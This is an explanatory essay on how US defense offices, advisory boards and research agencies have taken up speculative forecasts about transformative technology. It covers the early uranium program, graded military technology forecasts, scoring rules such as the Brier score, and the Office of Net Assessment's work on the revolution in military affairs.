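# How defense institutions have handled speculative forecasts about transformative technology

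## The offices that look ahead for the military, and what counts as taking up a forecast

Armed forces have to choose technology long before anyone knows how it will turn out. A navy may sail a ship ordered this year for forty years, and a rival's invention can make it obsolete well before then, so most large militaries pay some people to look decades ahead. In the United States, where the public record is fullest, this work is spread across small offices, advisory boards, research agencies and contractors, most of them created during the Cold War. Scientists, engineers and writers have told these bodies that machines would build products atom by atom, that computers would match the human mind, and that people might then lose control of those computers. The fate of each claim depended partly on which body heard it, because these bodies differ greatly in what they can do.

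### Who listens, and with what powers

The Office of Net Assessment (ONA) dates from 1973. Net assessment is the long-range comparison of rival states' military strengths and weaknesses. It is meant to diagnose problems and leave the choice of programs to others. ONA's director answers to the Secretary of Defense. Andrew Marshall, an economist from the research corporation RAND, held the post until 2015 and worked mostly by commissioning studies and bringing people together for discussions. The office's memorandum *RMA Update* (Office of the Secretary of Defense, 1994) describes historical research on the 1920s and 1930s and three-day roundtables with each of the services. According to CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, ONA had a dozen or so staff and a research budget of roughly $20 million, which Pentagon people call "budget dust". It bought reports but not prototypes, and it had no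 power to write rules. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth abolished ONA in March 2025 (Breaking Defense, *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists*, 2025) and restored it that October with a smaller budget. A historical list of senior posts from the Department of Defense (2026) still puts Net Assessment among the "former and disestablished" ones, so its current status is unclear from outside.

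Unlike ONA, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has money to build things. The Eisenhower administration created it in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, and in recent years it has spent around four billion dollars a year on high-risk research. Individual program managers, who usually stay only a few years, choose the projects and give contracts to companies and universities. The agency's director answers to the under secretary of defense for research and engineering. DARPA can pay for a demonstration, but it cannot make the Army or the Navy buy the result.

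The Defense Science Board, a committee of civilian experts created in 1956, could only advise. Its charter, quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Defense Science Board*, had it give independent advice to the Secretary of Defense and other senior officials. In January 2026 Hegseth merged it with the younger Defense Innovation Board. The War Department (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, presented the merger as ending an era of "indecisive overlapping groups". The successor, the Science, Technology and Innovation Board, is supposed to judge the strategic value of emerging science, according to George Washington University's *EEM Grad Tom Mooney Appointed* (2026), and it reports to the same under secretary as DARPA.

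JASON is an independent group of academic scientists, many with security clearances, who since 1960 have spent part of each summer on technical questions from government agencies. The agencies pay for the answers and may do what they like with them. RAND is a nonprofit that grew out of a 1946 Army Air Forces project and does contract research, so other offices can use it as extra staff. ONA, for instance, commissioned a RAND estimate that China was spending about $140 billion a year on defense. *The Man From ONA*, published in The Nation in 1999, attacked that figure as more than double other high-end estimates.

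The services have had their own study groups, which answer to the service's civilian secretary or senior officer. The Air Force's Scientific Advisory Board and the Army Science Board bring in outside experts. The Navy's Strategic Studies Group, which ran from 1981 to 2016, took officers out of their ordinary jobs for about a year to work on new concepts for the Chief of Naval Operations.

None of these bodies can write a rule that binds the whole military. The Secretary of Defense can do so by directive and Congress by statute, while each service can bind its own people by regulation. If a forecaster persuades an advisory panel, the panel must still persuade someone who has the authority to make rules.

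### Two kinds of claim

A speculative forecast is a claim that a technology will exist and matter greatly, made before anyone has demonstrated it and while engineers have no agreed path to it. The largest of these forecasts concern transformative technology, meaning technology that people expect to change the balance of power or the way societies work. Molecular manufacturing and artificial general intelligence (AGI) would qualify, but a somewhat faster missile would not. Molecular manufacturing is the engineer Eric Drexler's proposal to build products atom by atom with programmable nanoscale machines. AGI is AI able to do nearly any intellectual task a person can.

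Most such forecasts make a capability claim, that the technology will give power to whoever has it. Some also make a hazard claim, that it may harm everyone, including the side that builds it. Both appear in the Federation of American Scientists' 2017 summary of a JASON study of AI. For the capability claim, the study called AI the key to a strategy that would give the United States "a unique, asymmetric advantage over near-peer adversaries". For the hazard claim, the summary mentions a revolt of robots against their creators, but treats it as far off and perhaps permanently fictional. A more sober version of that hazard is called loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot correct or stop them.

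A frightening capability claim is easily mistaken for a hazard claim. The warning that an enemy may build a technology first is a capability claim, because the danger lies in the enemy's power, and the usual response is to build the technology faster. With a hazard claim, building faster may bring the harm sooner. Some physicists' worry that Hitler's physicists would build an atomic bomb first was a capability claim, while the worry that such a bomb might ignite the atmosphere was a hazard claim.

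### Four levels of uptake

Uptake is what an institution does with a forecast, and it comes in four levels. Officials may hear the forecast, in a meeting or at a conference. They may study it by assigning people to examine it and report back. They may fund work on it. Or they may change their rules because of it, such as rules about who may do the research or what tests a system must pass before use.

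Each level represents more commitment than the last, but the levels are a crude measure of belief, because an official can pay a small sum just to get rid of a visitor. Institutions also don't always go through the levels in order, and one may restrict a line of research while spending almost nothing on it. "Funded" can mean a few thousand dollars or a few billion, so the amount always needs to be stated. All of these complications arose with the atomic bomb.

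### The Uranium Committee, 1939 to 1941

In January 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, learned that German chemists had split the uranium atom. If the splitting released spare neutrons, these might split further atoms in a chain reaction, which might drive a bomb. According to Szilard's recollections, *America 1938 through November 1940*, Enrico Fermi, a Nobel laureate at Columbia University, first answered this idea with "Nuts!" When Szilard and their colleague Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi said that the possibility was remote, perhaps ten percent. Rabi replied that ten percent was not remote if it meant they might die of it. Fermi and Szilard largely agreed about the physics but disagreed about which mistake would be worse. Szilard thought that they both wanted to be conservative. Fermi took this to mean playing the possibility down, while Szilard took it to mean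 assuming the bomb would work and preparing accordingly.

On 3 March Szilard and Walter Zinn found that uranium did release neutrons, about two for each one it absorbed. That same month Columbia's George Pegram telephoned the Navy Department and arranged for Fermi to explain the matter. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the government's official history, records that the Navy expressed interest and asked Fermi's group to keep it informed, but that nothing else came of the meeting. In July Szilard asked a Navy adviser for research money and learned that the Navy had almost no way to support such work, which left the forecast at the first level.

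Szilard bypassed the armed services and drafted a letter to President Roosevelt, which Albert Einstein signed and the economist Alexander Sachs carried to the White House in October. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Roosevelt told his aide, "This requires action!" He appointed an Advisory Committee on Uranium, chaired by Lyman Briggs, director of the National Bureau of Standards. Colonel Keith Adamson represented the Army and Commander Gilbert Hoover represented the Navy.

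The committee met on 21 October 1939, with Szilard, Sachs and the physicists Eugene Wigner and Edward Teller among the guests. By Szilard's account, they wanted the government's blessing to take to private foundations, rather than money. But Teller, passing on the views of an absent colleague, mentioned a ceiling of $15,000, and Adamson, the Army's representative, asked how much they needed. Szilard said about $2,000 for graphite, or perhaps $6,000 with the experiments that would follow. Adamson replied at length that it was naive to think a new explosive could contribute much to defense. He said that it usually took two wars to find out whether a new weapon was any good, and that in the end the morale of the troops won wars. Wigner interrupted to say he had always supposed that weapons were important and were why the Army needed so much money. If morale was what counted, he said, perhaps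 someone should look at cutting the Army's budget. Adamson then told him they could have the $2,000.

The story against the colonel needs some qualification, because the physicists offered him much less than a bomb. Five days after the meeting, in *The Possibility of a Large-Scale Experiment in the Immediate Future*, Szilard (1939) told Briggs that nobody could yet forecast with any assurance whether a pile of uranium and graphite would sustain a chain reaction, because nobody knew well enough how strongly carbon absorbs slow neutrons. If it absorbed many, the large experiment was bound to fail. If it absorbed very few, everyone would be in favor. For a value in between, the only way to find out was to build the pile, with about 100 metric tons of graphite at $33,000 and up to 20 tons of uranium oxide at $100,000. The graphite the committee was paying for would be used to measure the absorption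 first. In a memorandum to the Union Carbide company on 18 October, Szilard (1939) had put the odds on the large experiment at "fifty-fifty". Civilians were cautious too. Union Carbide declined to give him any graphite free, and one of its executives objected that he was being asked to gamble with the stockholders' money.

The committee reported on 1 November that, if the reaction proved explosive, uranium might yield bombs "with a destructiveness vastly greater than anything now known". Roosevelt read the report and "wished to keep it on file", according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Early Government Support* (2014), and it stayed there for months. The Army and Navy each provided half of the $6,000, which did not reach Columbia until February 1940. Szilard reckoned that nobody in the United States ran a chain-reaction experiment between the end of June 1939 and the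 spring of 1940.

Some of the delay had technical causes. Teller's early calculations suggested that a bomb might need 30 tons of uranium, far too much for an aircraft to carry. Fear of blame also contributed. Szilard recalled that when a technical subcommittee of physicists met in 1940, the chairman announced that he would dissolve it at the end of the session. About half a million dollars was by then under discussion, and if the chain reaction failed, Congress might investigate why the government had spent so much on the advice of men who were not American citizens of long standing.

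In June 1940 Roosevelt moved the Uranium Committee under the new National Defense Research Committee, run by the engineer Vannevar Bush. Restrictions on membership and publication came before any large increase in funding. The Department of Energy's *Committee on Uranium* recounts that Bush kept foreign-born scientists off the committee in deference to Army and Navy views. These scientists had brought the forecast to the government. Scientists also set up a voluntary system for withholding papers on uranium. Columbia received a $40,000 contract that November. A year later the government had approved sixteen uranium projects worth about $300,000 in all. Smyth compares that total with the budget of a single radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which ran to several million dollars.

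A British document changed the scale. The *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* (Frisch and Peierls, 1940), written by two refugee physicists in England, had described a "super-bomb" with the energy of 1,000 tons of dynamite. The British government set up a panel of scientists, the MAUD Committee, to investigate, and in July 1941 the committee reported that it had begun "with more skepticism than belief" and had changed its mind (MAUD Committee, 1941). It estimated that about 25 pounds of uranium-235, the rare form of the metal that fissions most readily, would explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT. A plant to separate enough of it for three bombs a month would cost about £5 million, and the material for the first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. The bomb and the gun to fire it would fit in a modern bomber. The committee conceded that nobody could test the main principle on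 a small scale, so a government would have to commit itself before it had proof.

Szilard had asked for help in finding out whether something was possible. The MAUD report set out what to build, at what price and by when. With that engineering path, the bomb was almost no longer a speculative forecast. Gosling's *The Manhattan Project* credits the report with helping the American effort "turn the corner", both for its specific plans and for its authors' standing with Bush and the President. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences (1941) also contributed, sending in its own assessment of a uranium-235 bomb on 6 November. By then, though, Bush had already put the British findings to Roosevelt, who agreed to broaden the program, so the British report probably carried more weight. The war also mattered, as did Bush himself, who could see the President and whose job was to turn science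 into weapons. Late in 1941 he decided that the chances justified an "all out" effort, in Smyth's words, and he announced the new organization shortly before the attack on Pearl Harbor. The proposed budget for 1943 gave the Army's engineers $54 million and the scientists about $30 million. The work had been divided between them in June 1942, about two years and eight months after Adamson promised the graphite money.

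### Gaps in the record

Much of what we know about the October meeting comes from Szilard, who described it long afterward, when he had already turned out to be right. Smyth's history lists the people present and the main recommendations but leaves out the speech about morale.

Secrecy limits what we can know about later decades. Many of ONA's products were highly classified, and some went to "only one or two consumers", as the political scientist Eliot Cohen wrote in a passage that The New York Times (2025) quotes. The advisory boards also do some of their work in private. The new Science, Technology and Innovation Board held a three-day meeting in May 2026 that was closed to the public, according to the Department of Defense's *Science, Technology and Innovation Board; Notice of Federal advisory Committee Meeting* (2026). When no public study of a forecast exists, officials may have ignored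 it or studied it in secret.

Forecasts that nobody took up are harder still to trace. Fermi's visit to the Navy in March 1939 gets a few lines in the official history because the bomb worked. If carbon had absorbed too many neutrons and no other route had opened, few people would remember the visit, and Adamson would look sensible for doubting the idea and risking only a few thousand dollars of the Army's money on it. An unknown number of such meetings ended with a polite request to keep the office informed, and some of the visitors were surely wrong. The surviving cases therefore cannot show how often defense institutions reject good forecasts, or how often their skepticism saves them from bad ones. Contracts and directives are better documented than conversations, so the evidence is generally firmer for what institutions paid for or ordered than for what their officials heard and did not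 pursue.

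## Long-range technology studies and how accurate they have been

Forecasts that officers hear in meetings usually leave little trace, but the services also commission large technology studies that put their forecasts in print, so anyone can check them twenty years later. A few people have done so, some with Pentagon funding, and their results are the closest thing to a track record for official military forecasting.

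The American series starts with *Toward New Horizons* (1945), the report of an Army Air Forces committee chaired by the aerodynamicist Theodore von Kármán at the end of the Second World War. It surveyed the technology that the war had produced, discussed the implications and suggested what research to fund next. The National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) describes it as arguably the beginning of modern technology forecasting. Von Kármán stressed unmanned aircraft, advanced propulsion, all-weather sensors and target-seeking missiles, all of which later became very important. But the committee was largely extrapolating from existing technology, since early versions of several of these had already flown during the war, including Germany's V-1 flying bomb and its jet fighters.

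### How expert opinion becomes a list

The Army's version, STAR21, followed the usual procedure. The Army paid the National Research Council, which runs studies for the National Academies, to identify the technologies most likely to matter to ground warfare in the next century. According to the council's *STAR 21* (1992), the organizers divided the science among eight groups, covering fields from computing and robotics to propulsion and the weather. Each group assessed the state of the art and forecast what would be available within 10 to 15 years, early enough for the Army to build it into equipment by 2020. A separate panel looked 30 years ahead and identified 11 broad trends, including an "information explosion" and the control of processes at the nanometer scale. The panel advised that the Army would benefit from these trends only if it kept funding basic research at a steady level. The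 Army then used the study in preparing its main planning document for science and technology.

For *New World Vistas* (1995), the Air Force's Scientific Advisory Board started with what the service would want to be able to do and inferred which technologies that would require. In the volume on aircraft and propulsion, the board matched technologies to each proposed system and graded the importance of each technology. Other volumes were less systematic. *An Assessment of the Science and Technology Predictions in the Army's STAR21* (Lyons, Chait and Willcox, 2008), which also compares the services' studies, cites the munitions volume's proposal for a missile that would protect an aircraft by shooting down other missiles. The volume did not explain what prevented anyone from building it already. Such a passage is closer to a request than a forecast, which makes it hard to judge as right or wrong.

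The senior Army scientists whom Lyons and colleagues interviewed thought they already knew the trends in their own fields, but they still wanted long-range technology studies to help justify their programs and budgets to the Army's leaders. Specialists therefore have a reason to be optimistic about their own specialty, since including it in a study can help them get funding. Lyons and colleagues noticed signs of bias from particular participants in STAR21 and recommended balancing the committees.

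### The Delphi method

Researchers at RAND knew that expert panels had weaknesses, and during the 1950s and 1960s they worked out a procedure, the Delphi method, that was meant to correct some of them. When experts meet in person, a senior or talkative member can sway the others, and people dislike backing down in front of colleagues, so the Delphi method keeps the experts apart.

An organizer first sends experts a questionnaire asking which developments to expect. The organizer merges the answers into one list and asks each expert for the date by which each development has an even chance of happening. The organizer then sends everyone the median date and the range that holds the middle half of the answers, without names. Experts whose dates fall outside the range may change them or explain why they won't, and the organizer shares the explanations anonymously in the next round. The rounds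 continue until the dates stop moving much, and the final medians and ranges are the forecast. The dates usually converge, but the procedure can't show whether this is because experts have learned something or because they are tired of being outliers.

Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer used the method at RAND for their *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964), which covered subjects such as automation, medicine and weapons. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) checked 61 of the report's forecasts. Mullins counted a forecast as a success if its date was wrong by no more than 30 percent of the time between the forecast and that date. Under this generous rule, a 1964 forecast for 2000 could be almost eleven years off in either direction and still succeed. Even so, only ten or eleven of the 61 succeeded, or roughly one in six (Mullins's count and percentage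 disagree slightly).

The wording of the forecasts may explain some of those failures. Gordon and Helmer's experts expected the military to be using a "lightweight, rocket-type personnel armament" by 1984, but the bazooka, which fits that description, had been in service since 1942. Mullins's researchers suspected they were misreading the forecast. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, gives other examples from the same study, including a forecast that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that did well only on IQ tests would count, or one that beat people at chess.

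Military writers were hardly more exact half a century later. In *Policy Challenges of Accelerating Technological Change*, a National Defense University paper, Kadtke and Wells (2014) wrote that general-purpose AI "may be available within a decade". Because they wrote "may", no outcome could have proved them wrong. Even a firmer forecast would have been hard to judge, since by 2024 anyone could discuss almost any subject with a chatbot, but people still disagreed about whether that was general intelligence.

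### Grading STAR21

In 2008 the Army's chief scientist, Thomas Killion, wanted to know how well STAR21 had done. Lyons and colleagues, at the National Defense University, asked senior Army scientists and engineers, mostly by telephone and e-mail. The graders sorted 104 topics by whether STAR21 had been about right, underestimated progress, overestimated it, been wrong, or missed the topic entirely. They also gave each section a letter grade from A to F.

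The topics divided about evenly among four of the categories. The graders listed only six as "underestimated": distributed computer processing, computer memories, optoelectronics and photonics, biological markers for medical diagnosis, functional materials (materials that do something other than bear loads), and manufacturing at the nanoscale. The overall grade was about C, which is perhaps a little severe, since ten of the nineteen sections got a B, seven a C and two a D. But of the 84 entries in the appendix's category lists for things that STAR21 did forecast, the graders put only 28, a third, under "about right".

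The STAR21 panels' worst errors were omissions. They did not foresee the World Wide Web, the spread of personal computers connected to it, or the wireless revolution. They also missed small drones and the use of robots against roadside bombs. Lyons and colleagues fairly note that few technologists of the time could have predicted the rapid growth of information technology. *New World Vistas* did cover the internet, wireless networks and handheld satellite navigation, but it came out three years later, when the public was already using web browsers.

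Another National Defense University analysis, quoted by Kadtke and Wells, found that the areas the Army's forecasting missed "were all stimulated by developments outside DoD" (the Department of Defense). The market had adopted these technologies very quickly, with unintended consequences for security. Kadtke and Wells also cite an estimate that the department's share of the world's researchers had fallen from about one in 20 in the 1970s to about one in 800. If that is roughly right, panels of people who know defense research will foresee a shrinking share of new technology.

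The grades warrant some caution. Most graders worked from the shorter summary volume, and John Lyons and colleagues found that some developments the graders counted as missed appeared elsewhere in the study. Lyons was also one of the two graders for the section on computing, AI and robotics, which got a C.

That section also shows how much a forecast's grade can depend on when it is graded. The graders found that expert systems, programs that reason from rules supplied by specialists, had progressed less than predicted. They listed neural networks, programs that learn from examples, as both overestimated and wrong, and remarked that they had "not taken hold, at least not in the Army". This was a reasonable verdict given STAR21's horizon of 10 to 15 years. Within a few years of the review, however, neural networks had become the dominant method in image and speech recognition, and they now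 underlie all the leading AI systems. A grader today would probably say that the panel picked the right technology but got the date wrong.

### Counting hits across many forecasts

The Pentagon's research office also paid for a broader count, since grading one study shows little about forecasting in general. The contractor, the Tauri Group, began with 310 verifiable forecasts and extended the work in a 2012 report by Carie Mullins. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), analysts extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 government, industry and university documents. Of these, 2,092 were specific enough to assess, and the team established what had happened in 1,055 cases. Six of the eight forecasting methods did better than a theoretical random guess. Forecasts that extended numerical trends did best, and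 short-range forecasts did better than long-range ones.

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013), the journal article from the earlier round, adds that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Under the same 30 percent rule, about 38 or 39 percent of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14 percent of longer-range forecasts did.

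The military has also produced a much more favorable assessment. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) examined 81 forecasts from the 1990s about ground warfare in or around 2020. They came from a magazine article, a think-tank report, a scholarly book, an Army project and a thriller by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists judged how far each forecast had come true on a scale from 0 to 1. A technology counted as having arrived if a tested prototype existed anywhere in the world, if someone offered it for sale, or if any force was using it, even experimentally. The average score was 0.76.

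The gap between Fye et al.'s 14 percent and Kott and Perconti's 0.76 is partly due to different scoring rules. Fye et al. asked whether an event happened near a stated year, so a technology that arrived far earlier than predicted counted as a failure. Kott and Perconti asked only whether it existed by the deadline. They also left out statements too vague to assess and removed the forecasters' caveats, so that "possible, if research succeeds" became "will be available". Many of the forecasts were modest, such as one for a guided mortar round. Some contradicted each other. One source predicted a working electromagnetic gun on an aerial gunship, while another predicted that no ground or air platform would have one, so at least one of them was bound to get some credit. Kott was the chief scientist of the Army Research Laboratory and Perconti was its director, and such forecasts help to justify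 the laboratory's long-term work.

The comparison between fields is more trustworthy than the average, because the same assessors applied the same rules throughout. Forecasts about sensing, computing, communications and command averaged 0.87, and forecasts about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had found a similar pattern in a hundred innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener called very likely in 1967. An expert panel judged fewer than half of them good and timely, but about 80 percent of those in computers and communications. Albright attributed the difference to steady trends in computing power and cost that were already visible in 1967. This fits the Tauri Group's finding about numerical trends. It also shows the method's limit, since forecasters can extend decades of data on chip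 performance but have no such data for a technology that nobody has demonstrated.

Mullins's 2018 follow-up, commissioned by the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, covered economics and population as well as technology. Of its 435 verified forecasts, 152 (35 percent) succeeded. Forecasts more than 20 years ahead did no worse than those for 10 years ahead (36 against 34 percent), perhaps partly because the 30 percent rule gives longer-range forecasts a wider window. Forecasts made by extending numerical trends succeeded 48 percent of the time, and those made by asking experts 16 percent. But almost all the expert forecasts came from Gordon and Helmer, so the low figure could reflect their questions as much as their method.

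Muehlhauser, who had commissioned the work, doubted that anyone could learn much from it. Forecasters rarely said how confident they were, and nobody knew how hard the questions had been. Difficulty matters because a forecaster can build an excellent record by making only easy predictions, such as that the world's population will stay above five billion. Muehlhauser also found the random-guess baselines in both Fye et al. and Mullins unconvincing.

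None of these percentages is a usable base rate for the speculative forecasts that concern defense institutions most. The scorers could include only forecasts with a clear event and a date, and visionary forecasts often have neither. Kott and Perconti, for example, excluded Andrew Krepinevich's 1992 assessment of a coming "military-technical revolution" because it set no time horizon, although they thought it insightful and prescient. They also did not count technologies that arrived without being forecast, so their method would not have penalized the panel that missed the Web. They admit that this omission is a profound limitation, because failing to foresee an important weapon is as serious as predicting one that never comes.

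### Markets and tournaments

Two American research agencies tried to avoid these problems by asking people for numerical forecasts and then scoring their accuracy. DARPA's Policy Analysis Market was designed to let traders buy and sell contracts on political, economic and military events in the Middle East. If a contract pays a dollar when an event happens and trades at 30 cents, the traders collectively put the chance at about 30 percent. The designers hoped that people with good information would trade on it and make the prices more accurate.

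In July 2003 Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan denounced the Pentagon's planned market as a way to bet on terrorism. Its website had used an assassination and a missile attack as sample contracts, and critics worried that someone might profit from an attack they had helped to plan. The Pentagon cancelled the market the next day. Trading had not started, so nobody could yet measure the market's accuracy, and accuracy played no part in the decision. Supporters replied that the sums would have been too small to tempt a terrorist and that the prices might have given useful warning.

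The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the intelligence agencies' counterpart to DARPA, ran a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015. Teams from universities and research groups recruited people to estimate the probability of world events, such as a certain leader leaving office by a certain date. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. It trained some of its volunteers in probability, grouped the best ones into teams, and gave extra weight to people with good records when combining forecasts. The project did so well that IARPA dropped the competing teams after two years.

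The tournament used the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. In its simplest form, it is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 0.8 therefore scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Lower is better, and someone who answers 0.5 to everything always gets 0.25. (The tournament added up the squares for both possible answers, which doubles these figures.)

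The rule rewards honest forecasts. If an event has probability *p* and a forecaster says *f*, the score will average *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)². The first term comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, and the forecaster can't change it. The second is a penalty that is zero only when *f* equals *p*. If the chance is really 80 percent, a forecast of 0.8 will average 0.16, while a bold 1.0 or a cautious 0.6 will average 0.20.

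Scores like these let researchers show that some people forecast consistently better than others, which panels and Delphi studies had no good way to do. But scoring required questions that resolved quickly. Muehlhauser points out that most of the Good Judgment Project's forecasts had horizons of one to six months, so they provide little evidence about forecasts of ten years or more. Tetlock's earlier study of political experts included questions with horizons of up to 25 years, but the results published in 2005 mostly covered one to five years. Accuracy declined toward chance at the longer end of that range, though less sharply than Muehlhauser had expected from how people usually cite the finding.

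### Why a good average says little about rare events

Even a tournament that ran for decades would be a weak test of forecasts about transformative technology, because the Brier score barely penalizes a forecaster for treating a remote danger as impossible. If a catastrophe has a 1 percent chance of happening this year and a forecaster puts the chance at zero, the average penalty for the mistake is (0 − 0.01)², or 0.0001. Saying 60 percent when the right answer is 70 percent carries an average penalty of 0.01, a hundred times as much. A forecaster who wants to win therefore does better to spend time refining answers about elections than deciding whether a remote danger has a chance of zero or 1 percent.

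Even when a rare event happens, failing to predict it barely worsens a forecaster's average score, because a question about a world-changing event has the same weight as one about a by-election. If a forecaster scores 0.04 on each of 99 ordinary questions and gives zero probability to a hundredth event that then occurs, the score on that last question is 1, the worst possible, but the average over all hundred is still just under 0.05.

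Alternatives such as the logarithmic score help with part of this. It depends on the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened, so the penalty has no limit when an event happens after a forecaster gave it zero probability. But it would still take a great many cases to tell a good estimate of a rare event from a bad one, and transformative technologies are too few and too different from one another to supply them. Given a hundred independent events with a 1 percent chance each, there is a 37 percent chance that none will happen. A forecaster who said "impossible" every time would then score slightly better than one who correctly said 1 percent.

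In early 1939, Fermi put the chance that a chain reaction was possible at ten percent. It did prove possible, so his estimate would have earned a Brier score of 0.81. But one event cannot show whether ten percent was a foolish estimate given the evidence he had. Rabi's objection was about the stakes, which the score does not measure.

A National Academies committee reached a similar view while advising the Pentagon's research office and the Defense Intelligence Agency on how to anticipate disruptive technologies. It criticized one forecasting system for focusing mostly on well-understood technologies and paying too little attention to "wild cards". The committee's second volume, *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (National Research Council, 2010), notes that some systems have users rank possible futures by likelihood, and argues that ranking them by importance and impact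 matters at least as much. That would at least keep unlikely possibilities with enormous consequences on the list. However, nobody has a rule for scoring such rankings, because the impact of a technology that never arrives can't be checked. An office that takes these possibilities seriously will also spend most of its time on things that do not happen.

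## Net assessment and the revolution in military affairs

The Office of Net Assessment (ONA) spent more than fifty years on questions that no forecasting tournament could score. Its best-known forecast was that sensors, computers and precision weapons would change war as much as the tank and the aircraft carrier had. This was a fairly cautious claim about capabilities, since early versions of the weapons already existed. The speculative part was the scale of the change. The forecast was largely right about the technology, but the Pentagon acted on it much less than ONA's reputation suggests.

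### How ONA worked

Most military analysts study either their own side's forces or the enemy's. *Quiet Transformation* (Maddrell 2003), a Navy commander's paper for the National War College, describes the Office of Net Assessment as one of very few agencies that could analyze data on both together. The office's governing directive required it to look for opportunities as well as threats.

ONA's staff told Maddrell that they thought in terms of generations and that their favorite words were "could" and "might". Andrew Marshall, the director, rarely gave them assignments, so they mostly chose their own subjects. They held war games and commissioned outside studies, including a set of essays on what the Macedonians, Romans, Mongols and Napoleon could teach about military advantage. The results went mainly to the Secretary of Defense. The staff kept a polite distance from the rest of the Pentagon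 so nobody would think Marshall was promoting a particular weapon.

ONA was supposed to limit itself to diagnosis, but this was difficult in practice. Its studies often described weapons their authors thought suitable, and one, *Asia 2025*, concluded that the United States should consider shifting its main strategic focus to Asia. Marshall's influence depended on who was Secretary of Defense. Maddrell lists Harold Brown, Dick Cheney and Donald Rumsfeld among those who made good use of him, while Caspar Weinberger and William Cohen preferred other advisers.

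### A Soviet theory about American weapons

In the 1970s the United States began developing weapons that would find tank formations far behind the front and destroy them with guided missiles. Many American officials saw these as better tools for a familiar job. Soviet officers thought they might be the start of a third revolution in warfare in one century. They called the combination a "reconnaissance-strike complex". As CSBA's *The Maturing Revolution in Military Affairs* explains, it would link wide-area sensors, such as an airborne radar, to computerized command and to missiles carrying guided munitions. In 1984 Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff, said that such developments could increase the destructive potential of conventional weapons "by at least an order of magnitude" and bring them closer to weapons of mass destruction. (CSBA, the Center for Strategic and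 Budgetary Assessments, is a Washington think tank that did work for ONA.)

The Soviet theorists concluded that if an army could hit targets accurately across a whole country at once, the difference between the front and the rear would disappear. Attacks would come with less warning, and a side that waited to be attacked might already have lost, so some of them inferred that a defender might have to strike first. The theorists also expected a second stage of the revolution, with lasers, particle beams and robotics.

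ONA noticed these writings in the mid-to-late 1970s. Marshall recalled in a foreword to Krepinevich's *The Military-Technical Revolution* (2002) that the Americans were laying the groundwork for the revolution while the Soviets were doing the thinking about it. Because the Soviets seemed so worried, ONA first concluded that it would be useful to worry them more by investing further in these weapons. The theory did not have to be true for this purpose, as long as Soviet planners believed it.

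In the mid-1980s, Marshall and Charles Wolf led a working group that looked twenty years ahead for a government commission on long-term strategy. The group identified three likely changes for military planners to watch, including a major change in warfare over that period.

### The 1992 assessment

Andrew Krepinevich, an Army officer who had recently joined ONA, was assigned to test the idea. He and Marshall met on 24 January 1991, early in the air campaign against Iraq, and discussed how they might recognize a new blitzkrieg. Marshall observed that such changes had usually surprised armed forces. When the project formally started that August, he was still unsure whether anyone could do such an assessment.

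ONA normally relied on one person or a small group working with classified material. This time it set up many panels and used very few secrets, because Marshall hoped the participants would leave with a common vocabulary. The panels therefore served partly to persuade. They seemed to Marshall to reach a consensus that the Soviet theorists were right, but, as with the Delphi method, agreement alone was weak evidence.

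Krepinevich defined a military-technical revolution as new technology, built into military systems, combining with new ways of fighting and new forms of organization to change war fundamentally. Technology alone was not enough. In 1940 the French had tanks, aircraft and radios, as the Germans did, but they planned to use them to fight the First World War more effectively. Britain put its military aircraft under the Royal Air Force, so the planes on the Royal Navy's carriers were in effect tenants, and British carrier aviation fell behind. (Krepinevich allowed that geography also played a part, since the British thought of their island as a huge aircraft carrier.)

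Krepinevich thought that the United States in 1992 was at roughly the same stage of a military revolution as it had been in the early 1920s. In his account, the transistor had started the technological change in the 1950s, and satellites and guided weapons had followed. The Gulf War showed briefly how these technologies might work together, much as the battle of Cambrai in 1917 had shown what tanks might do. He thought that the transition could take another one or two decades and that military capabilities might rise tenfold or more. He did not say how to measure the increase, so nobody can check the figure.

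Krepinevich also predicted that war would become a contest between "hiders" and "finders", because a force that the enemy could see would probably not survive for long. He expected small, stealthy, mobile and closely networked systems to become more important, and called them "sunrise systems". They would often fire at targets beyond their own line of sight. Heavy tanks, crewed aircraft, large surface warships and large satellites were "sunset systems" that would gradually become less central. He did not want to scrap them at once, because the United States had no equal rival, its existing weapons were still very good, and an expensive new force might itself soon be obsolete.

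He left open, among other things, how fast the change would come and which ways of fighting would win. He thought that the United States, Japan and Germany or the European Union could already compete fully, and that France, Russia and China might join them over the next twenty years. The assessment ended with four questions for the Secretary: how to identify useful innovations, how to encourage them, how to change weapons buying so that units could experiment with small numbers of new systems, and what role allies should play. None of the questions covered the danger that both sides might feel pressure to strike first, which was the closest the Soviet theory came to a hazard claim.

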